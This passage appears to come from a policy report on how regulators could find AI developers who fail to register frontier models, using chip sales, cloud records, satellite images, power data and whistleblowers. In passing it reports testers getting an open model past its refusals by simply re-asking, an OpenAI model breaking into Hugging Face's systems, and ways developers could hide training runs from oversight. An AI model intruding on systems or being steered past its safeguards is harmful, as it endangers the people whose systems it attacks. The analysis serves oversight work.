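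Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 40% of its rated speed, would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, New York's threshold. A million untraced chips of that speed could therefore supply about a hundred such projects. Most of those chips are probably used for other work, since universities, banks and small cloud companies also buy AI chips. A regulator that wrote to every large buyer would mostly reach organizations with no duty to register.

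Records also become less reliable after the first sale. American rules require exporters to trace chips down the supply chain to the end user. However, the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, finds that enforcement gaps remain among resellers and distributors.

Estimates of chip smuggling to China give some idea of how much these records miss. A paper from the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same total performance. Its median is 660,000, about a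 third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch also counted nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting. These would account for about 45% of the smuggled computing power under the median estimate and 19% under the highest. These percentages are among the few available figures for how often hidden AI hardware is detected, and they depend on a total that nobody can observe. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the number of diverted chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* still treats it as an open question.

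Comparing two countries' trade records can expose shipments that neither country's records would reveal alone. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port on their way elsewhere, but a gap this large needs explaining. Epoch did not publish the comparison until September 2026, between nine months and almost three years after the shipments, and a developer could have trained several models in that time.

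Buyers keep records as well. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) reported in November on purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted. Public institutions often have to document their purchases, even when the seller shouldn't have sold to them. Private companies rarely publish similar records.

Smuggling is an extreme case, because the buyers can't get the chips lawfully and the sellers risk prison. A developer in New York or Paris can order chips from a distributor and has little reason to disguise the purchase, unless it already plans to hide the training run. Sales records therefore probably cover domestic developers better than they cover Chinese buyers. The smuggling estimates show how sales records can miss purchases when a buyer has a strong reason to hide.

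Some American policymakers want chips to report their location. According to Tavenner, officials increasingly favour location verification as a way to detect smuggling, though its cost and value are still debated. It could alert a regulator when chips sold to a company in one country turn up in another. It wouldn't help with chips that stay where the seller sent them, and it doesn't show what anyone runs on the chips.

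### Rented computing

A developer that rents its chips doesn't appear in sales records, but its cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the developer uses and for how long. The cloud company can therefore calculate the most computation the developer could have performed. If it checks its customers' identities, it also knows who controls each customer.

Governments mostly don't have this information. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that without customer checks the American government can't know how China is using rented computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure, although those based in the United States hold about 16 million of the 20 million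 H100-equivalents sold since 2022.

ChinaTalk tried to check its estimate of China's total AI computing power with a second method. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work and reached 2.8 million, but admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. Even an accurate national total wouldn't identify individual developers.

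Officials need records of server rentals as well as sales. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that the Singaporean company Megaspeed spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. An official reading Nvidia's sales records would have seen only the customer in Singapore. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

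The United States began to address remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule should stop companies getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company based elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

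The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than a decade to reach New York's. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and work as one. It also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. Centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

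Licence applications should give officials their first list of data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But the duty to apply depends on what the exporter knows, and an exporter several sales away from the data centre may know little about its customers. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, so officials will see more of the trade through those countries. They will learn nothing about an American or European start-up renting the same number of chips at home, because the rule depends on where the customer is based rather than what it trains.

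A general duty on cloud companies to report large customers would fill that gap, but it would produce many false leads. A popular chatbot can use thousands of chips to answer questions, and on a bill this looks much like training. Some developers also rent from several companies for ordinary commercial reasons, and each company sees only the computing power it supplies. Officials would have to combine the reports to tell whether a customer had enough computing power to cross a threshold.

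### Buildings, permits and satellite images

Anyone training a very large model on their own chips needs a large building that is easy to notice. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the biggest sites take just over one year to 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Officials who notice the construction can therefore ask, long before training starts, who will use the site.

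Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centres. They start from company announcements, news reports and social media, then look for the site in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling equipment, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. In one case, the researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

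Local governments hold much of the other evidence. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address and the owner. However, the named owner may be an obscure holding company. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often use such companies for as long as possible, and that Meta applied for one project as Wildcat LLC. A regulator with legal authority could require a holding company to disclose who owns it, which an outside researcher can't do. The United States has no public list of planned data centres like the ones for planned power plants.

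By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had put the share at 15% of chips. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the increase suggests that many sites were missing because nobody had looked for them yet. The map is still mostly American. Globaia's *The Build-out* shows 86 sites from Epoch's data, only three of them in China, and attributes the low number there to the limits of open sources.

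Satellite images can also mislead. Epoch's researchers first misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and so calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch publishes its general method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

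The largest gap is in knowing who uses a site. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent space from larger firms, and the arrangements for a particular building are often secret. A satellite image can therefore lead officials to a landlord but not to the developer.

### Why smaller sites are harder to see

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection changes with the size of a data centre. They report on a program, written by Joshua Clymer, that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample was tiny, and it included no sites that someone had tried to hide.

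The table gives their description of sites at three sizes. The times assume that each chip sustains 40% of 10^15 operations per second.

| Site, in H100 chips | Power | What is visible from above | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 9.5 months | 8 years |
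| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years | 79 years |

A single site small enough to escape notice would take years to train a model covered by New York's law. A 1,000-chip site could train a model that meets the EU's lower threshold within a year. Lowering a threshold to keep up with more efficient training would bring more small sites under the law, and small sites are the hardest for officials to detect.

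Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site work on its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. Companies have legitimate reasons to do this, such as a shortage of power at any one location. This matters to regulators because a site's size no longer limits the size of the model it helps to train.

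Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that officials could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to conceal them. They think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the first conclusion relies on a single open-source study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Electricity records

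AI chips use a lot of power and run day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. A utility can look for this pattern in its meter readings. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s, with their cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million U.S. commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

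Very few of the larger buildings have a flat enough load to be confused with a cluster of AI chips. Parshall found nearly constant use in six (0.8%) of a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, and in the equivalent of seven or eight in a national model of 492,000 such buildings. If the sample is representative, a search for constant loads would wrongly flag about 3,700 buildings nationwide, but if the model is right, it would flag fewer than ten. Koopmanschap and Barten list some likely sources of confusion, including cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. America had 137 identified mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

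Utilities have found smaller loads than these. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, to help find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued over the practice. In British Columbia, illegal growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at perhaps 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%. That comparison would not reveal an AI developer that pays for its electricity, but the developer's own meter would still record how much it uses.

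A cluster is harder to detect when it uses only a small share of a larger customer's electricity. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity that 16 H100s would not stand out. A developer relying on clusters of that size would need about 130 of them to perform 10^26 operations in two years. If inspectors chose sites at random, each visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster. For a 95% chance of finding at least one over the two years, they would need to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year.

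For a run of 10^25 operations, the developer would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. American workplace safety inspectors make roughly 30,000 a year, so this would take a second inspectorate nearly as large. Less favourable assumptions raise the figures to about 6,700 visits a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller. These figures assume that inspectors find the equipment whenever they visit the right building. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

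Parshall's figure of two years for a training run assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. At the current pace, he calculates, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting, because a later run on better equipment would overtake it. But a developer training that quickly would need more than five times as many clusters, so each visit would be more likely to find one, and the number of visits needed per year would stay about the same.

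### Published models, papers and job advertisements

Some developers reveal themselves by publishing their models. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can count its parameters. Officials would also need to know how much data the model was trained on to estimate its training compute and tell whether the law applied. Developers sometimes report the amount of data in a technical paper.

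Researchers may be able to tell from a model which chips its developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported in November that researchers had found "fingerprints" of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. Such traces could contradict a developer's account of its hardware. They wouldn't prove how the developer got access to the chips, which it might have rented abroad.

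Published models are good evidence that a developer exists and produce few false alarms, but they appear only after training has finished. By then, other people have also downloaded the model if it is open-weight. When a developer keeps its model in-house, this evidence may never appear.

Job advertisements can be an early sign of an unregistered developer. A company recruiting engineers to keep thousands of chips running together is probably planning a large AI project, unlike one hiring people to add a chatbot to its website. Employers, recruitment sites and visa offices hold records of this hiring. Such evidence would often be misleading, because cloud companies need the same engineers to run clusters for customers. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of eight proposals for verifying AI agreements included monitoring where researchers work, while six included satellites. Monitoring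 people's careers also raises privacy concerns.

### Employees, complaints and intelligence

People working on an AI project know things that satellites can't show, such as what a model is for and whether its developer has understated its training compute. In the EU, they can report possible violations securely through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The office also takes complaints from the public and from companies that build on a developer's model, and the European Commission says it will keep all these reports confidential.

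The more people know about a project, the more likely someone is to report it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 20 people has an 18% chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 100 people has a 63% chance. In practice, employees influence each other, and a small group of committed colleagues may all stay silent. Dividing a training run among many sites makes it harder to detect but involves more people. Parshall expects each small cluster to need a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians and building staff may also notice unusual equipment.

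Tips can also be wrong. An employee may know that a run used thousands of chips but not whether it crossed the threshold, and an angry former employee may exaggerate. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how many of the reports it receives are useful. Staff must also realise that the law applies to their employer before they can report it for failing to register, and this is less likely at a small firm with no legal department.

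Intelligence agencies have other sources, including informants, intercepted communications and better satellite images than companies can buy. These sources are most useful against foreign governments, which can ignore a regulator's letters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. But an agency may refuse to share what it knows with a civilian regulator, because using the information could expose the source. Governments have faced the same problem when deciding whether to demand inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites.

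A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the group's projection of how much AI computing power China could hide from all these methods together under a future agreement with the United States. The group thinks that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States enforces the agreement competently. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that exist today, that share would be between 20,000 and 280,000. Even the lower number could perform 10^26 operations in under five months. The group says its members had differing intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

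### Setting registered sites aside

All these sources turn up far more lawful sites than hidden ones, and a registry lets officials rule out many of the lawful ones. Suppose a country has 200 large computing sites, two of them run by unregistered developers. Officials use a screen, such as a search of electricity records, that flags 90% of unregistered developers' sites and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The 90% rate is ambitious. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international nuclear inspectors aim for about that detection rate when a state diverts a significant amount of material. Nobody has shown that an AI regulator could match it.

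Suppose that two of 200 sites are holdouts, run by developers who unlawfully avoid registering, and that screening flags 90% of holdouts and 5% of lawful sites. Without a registry, officials would have to screen all 200 sites. They would expect to flag 1.8 holdouts and 9.9 lawful sites, so only about 15% of their flags would be right. If 180 of the lawful sites had registered, officials could screen just the 20 unregistered sites. They would still expect to flag 1.8 holdouts but only 0.9 lawful sites, so about 67% of their flags would be right.

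| Lawful sites registered | Sites left to screen | Expected flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 11.7 | 15% |
| 100 | 100 | 6.7 | 27% |
| 180 | 20 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 190 | 10 | 2.2 | 82% |

The screen is no better at finding holdouts than before, but officials waste less time on false leads. With only 20 sites left, they could also skip the screen and visit every one. The last lawful sites to register make the most difference. The first 100 registrations raise the share of correct flags by only 12 percentage points, while the next 80 raise it by 40.

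Officials could get a similar improvement by combining two kinds of evidence. If a second screen were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 77% of the sites flagged by both would be holdouts, even without a registry, but officials would expect to find 81% of the holdouts instead of 90%. In practice the mistakes overlap, since a large hospital may have both heavy cooling equipment and a constant electrical load. American chemical regulators had the same trouble with lists that used different names and thresholds.

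The calculation also depends on registering sites, or at least being able to link developers to them. New York's registry will list developers' addresses and owners but not their data centres, so officials would have to ask registered developers where they train their models before excluding any sites.

### Undeclared runs at registered sites

Excluding registered sites from the screen is dangerous if a registered site can host an undeclared training run. Suppose one of the two hidden projects is inside a registered data centre. Its developer might own the site or rent space from a landlord who registered honestly. A screen limited to unregistered sites would miss that project, and officials would expect to find only 45% of the hidden projects.

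Parshall separates two questions that arms inspectors ask: whether a country has declared all its relevant equipment, and whether it uses that equipment as declared. Satellite images and sales records mainly help with the first. For the second, a regulator can begin by comparing a site's computing capacity with its declared work. A site with 20,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of their rated speed can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If its declared work adds up to 1.5 × 10^26, the remaining 10^26 is enough to train another model at New York's threshold. That gap would be a reason to ask for usage logs, but it wouldn't prove a hidden training run, because the operator might have left the chips idle.

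Power measurements could help to show whether a data centre is training AI. Training draws power in a more regular rhythm than answering users' questions, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for recognising that rhythm from a meter outside the chips. It tests the method on simulated power data, so the method's performance in a busy data centre with many tenants is less certain. Some other kinds of computing can also look like training.

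*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a plant's design as well as its operation. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its plans to check for undeclared rooms full of chips. Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment could confirm how much they delivered. These checks are costly, so a regulator would probably reserve them for the largest sites or those whose declared work falls well short of their capacity.

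### From a flag to a registration

A flag is only a reason to look more closely, and the easiest next step is to send a letter asking for an explanation. The owner of a cold store can explain its electricity bill in a few minutes. A cloud company can name the tenant using most of a building, if the law requires it to answer. Developers have more reason to answer a letter from the EU's AI Office, which can fine them if they don't.

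If the answer is missing or implausible, officials may need to visit the site. Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes, and that inspectors can obtain administrative warrants for commercial premises. A visit could confirm that a building is full of AI chips, but inspectors would still need logs, contracts or interviews to learn who trained a model there and how much computation it took.

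The regulator then has to decide whether the law covers the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes deciding which companies to include as one of the early choices California faces in implementing its frontier AI law. In Europe, the Commission can then designate the model itself, whereas New York can only seek penalties.

These steps take time that a regulator may not have. A developer with 20,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days, so two months of correspondence would take up 40% of that time. Officials who begin with construction permits or chip sales have a better chance of completing their inquiries before training ends.

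## What coverage is realistic for AI

A single coverage rate for AI would depend mostly on which developers it counted. Suppose 45 of 50 companies that train large models register, and so do 25 of 500 groups that substantially modify models published by others. Coverage is 90% for the companies and 5% for the groups, but 13% overall, which describes neither well. Separate estimates for each kind of developer would be more useful, starting with those that train the largest models, because their number is the least uncertain.

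### How many developers cross the thresholds

No government has published a count of highly capable AI models. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, which is the EU's threshold. Epoch searched recent releases from companies with enough chips to train such a model, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded open models. It couldn't rule out that another 22 models also met the threshold. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so today's total is higher.

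Twelve developers trained the 33 models, 19 of which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other nine developers include Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A regulator that wrote only to well-known AI laboratories would probably have missed Aramco.

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is 8 × 10^25, the true figure could therefore easily be 3.6 × 10^25 or 1.8 × 10^26, and only the larger figure is above New York's threshold. Outsiders can tell roughly which developers are near a threshold, but often can't tell whether they have crossed it.

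Only forecasts exist for the number of models above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures include only publicly known models that Epoch considers notable, and count all versions built on one main training run as a single model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead divided the expected supply of computing power among models of different sizes. It forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and warned that these were probably underestimates.

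The number of companies a registry would need to cover can be estimated from Epoch's list, which has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 would mean about 11 developers, and the range of 10 to 80 models would mean 4 to 29. By the end of 2028, roughly 37 to 111 developers would be above the EU's threshold. The ratio will change, and some of these companies will have closed or stopped training models, but the totals are small enough for officials to follow up each missing filing by telephone.

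### Who has the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator that could question those five companies about their customers would learn who was using most of that computing power.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, 615,000. With all its chips running at 40% of their rated speed, SpaceXAI could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in under five days.

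These five laboratories are the easiest to register, but they don't use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest runs ordinary services or belongs to companies with no plans to train a large model. Still, 10,000 H100s, less than 2% of what SpaceXAI was using, are enough to reach New York's threshold in under ten months. Concentration makes a registry likely to include the biggest developers, but others could still exceed the threshold.

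### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, though newer models may have used more. An estimate posted with *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong puts Anthropic's Mythos at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold, but it relies on guesses about the company's chips. As ordinary models use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more of them each year.

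Developers also learn to build capable models that stay below the compute threshold. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its data show that the link between compute and capability has become weak.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | EU |
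| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | EU and New York |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | EU |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | None |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. It also matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 may have been inefficient, but Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute. Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Neither Kimi K2.5 nor DeepSeek-V3.2 would have triggered the EU's duty to notify.

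GPT-5 may not have been a frontier model under New York's definition. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's main training run than for its predecessor's, reversing the pattern of every earlier GPT model. A company-based registry would still list OpenAI if any of its other models passed New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. A smaller company whose only highly capable model fell below that threshold would have no reason to file.

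Distillation can widen this gap. A developer asks a large model many questions and trains a smaller one on the answers, so the smaller model acquires some of the larger one's abilities without repeating its training. Training a smaller model with 10^11 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating 10^11 of those tokens with a large model of 10^12 active parameters would add about 2 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter per token. Even if the law counted both, the total would be well under 10^25.

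*Beyond Training* lists other ways to get a frontier model's abilities without crossing a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a trained model. Running a model for longer can also improve its performance, and it requires no extra training. In a study of hacking ability reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with. With ten million tokens and the same training compute, it could handle tasks that take a human 10.5 hours.

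Lawmakers can't solve these problems just by moving the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can change it, but the AI Act has no formula for updating it automatically, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Raising the threshold would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the capable models trained with less compute. Lowering it to 4 × 10^24 would cover Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, along with many models that are no cause for concern. A rule could instead require a filing for any model that matches the previous year's registered models on agreed tests. That would have covered both Chinese models, but developers would find out only after training that they had to file.

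### How far open-weight models trail

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so the gap between open and closed models determines how soon anyone can get an ability that only a few registered companies have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding when a publicly released closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

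Other measurements give longer gaps:

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the July one from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on AISI's tests.

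The measured gap between open models and the leaders depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open models may therefore look closer to the leaders than they are. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. None of these comparisons include laboratories' unreleased models.

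Open models can do serious damage even when they trail the leading models by several months. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, to study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the leading models of a year or less before. Chip sales and satellite images wouldn't help officials find people running these small models.

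### Registering a model after its weights are public

AISI describes the risk of misuse from open-weight models as irreversible because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Registering such a model after its release would tell officials who trained it and perhaps how, but not who has it.

Safeguards are also hard to maintain. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers didn't need to reverse its training and usually just asked again a few times. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the older closed models AISI used for comparison.

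Open weights have benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model without sending patients' data to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Officials can preserve those benefits without knowing about every copy, but they need to know about a highly capable model before its weights are public, while the developer can still test it further, delay it or decide not to publish. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't so far cover open models.

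### Estimating how many developers are missing

A regulator could estimate how many developers are unregistered by comparing the registry with an independent list, as with the chemical facilities. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture.

Suppose 40 developers are on the registry, 30 are on the independent list and 24 are on both. The registry therefore includes 24 of the 30, or 80%. If it includes the same share of all developers, then:

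estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together name 46 different developers, so the estimate implies that four are on neither. Because the lists are short, chance could throw the estimate off considerably. If the 30 were a random sample of all developers, the true coverage could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%.

The larger problem is that both lists may miss the same developers. Suppose ten more laboratories train models only for their own research, publish nothing and never register. They appear on neither list, so the regulator's counts are still 40, 30 and 24, and it still estimates a total of 50. The real total is 60, so coverage is 67%.

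Comparing Epoch's list of large models with the notifications the Commission receives would have this weakness. Epoch finds models through announcements, rankings and downloads, and companies that seek publicity are also more likely to notify. A list drawn from cloud bills or electricity records would be better, since a developer can't avoid those by keeping quiet. If 12 large developers appeared in electricity records and only six of them had registered, officials would have good reason to doubt the 80% figure.

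Poor record-keeping has the opposite effect. If officials missed two of the 24 matches because a developer's data centre was in a holding company's name, the estimated total would rise to about 55 and estimated coverage would fall to 73%, even though the number of registered developers had not changed.

### Estimates for each kind of developer

Nearly all large commercial laboratories will register if the law requires it. Officials already know who they are, just as New York's police knew the licensed handgun owners, most of whom answered their letters. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed its voluntary code. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received the AI Office's first information requests, though the Commission hasn't published the full list. A large laboratory is more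 likely to evade the law by leaving something out of its filing than by not filing. In March, an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026).

New York's definition excludes most well-funded companies with little revenue, much as the FAA's excludes light hobby drones. California's law has the same gap, although its whistleblower protections apply to these companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). In the EU, which has no revenue test, most would probably register, because they rent chips and depend on investors who would want them to comply. Some may not realize that a training run has crossed the threshold.

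A foreign developer with customers in a market has a reason to register there if it wants to keep them, as Apple did when it filed in China. But if a developer only publishes weights and has no staff or assets in Europe, regulators there cannot in practice make it register. Several of the best Chinese models were also trained efficiently enough to stay below the EU's threshold, so their developers could be missing from the register without breaking any rule. I expect coverage to vary more among foreign developers than in any other group.

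Foreign developers that stay out of the market have no duty to register, just as countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention are not bound by it. For now, relatively few may be able to match the largest American projects. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. But Kimi K2.5's results suggest that a developer with far less hardware can come close in capability.

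State projects are usually exempt, and even where they aren't, officials have little power over them. The nearest precedent is Syria's chemical weapons programme, which inspectors couldn't fully examine until the government fell. A private contractor that trains models for a ministry might register, which would reveal the company but not necessarily the project.

Most groups that modify open-weight models fall outside the EU's definition of a provider. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a group would have to use more than 10^25 operations to modify it before the EU treated the group as a provider, which would take 1,000 H100s over nine months. Removing the model's safeguards takes far less computation. The few groups that do pass the limit may not know they have.

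The ranges below are the author's judgment, not measurements. They assume a compulsory registry that uses the EU's current threshold and fines and has been running for a few years. They count developers, not models. The third column includes developers whose models are about as capable as registered ones, even if the law doesn't require them to register.

| Group | Coverage of those with a legal duty | Coverage of all with comparable models | Main reasons |
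|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial laboratories | 95–100% | 95–100% | Officials know them, and they have customers and lawyers |
| Well-funded companies with little revenue | 75–95% | 60–90% | They need investors and rented chips, but some train efficiently below the threshold. Under New York's revenue test, coverage would be close to zero |
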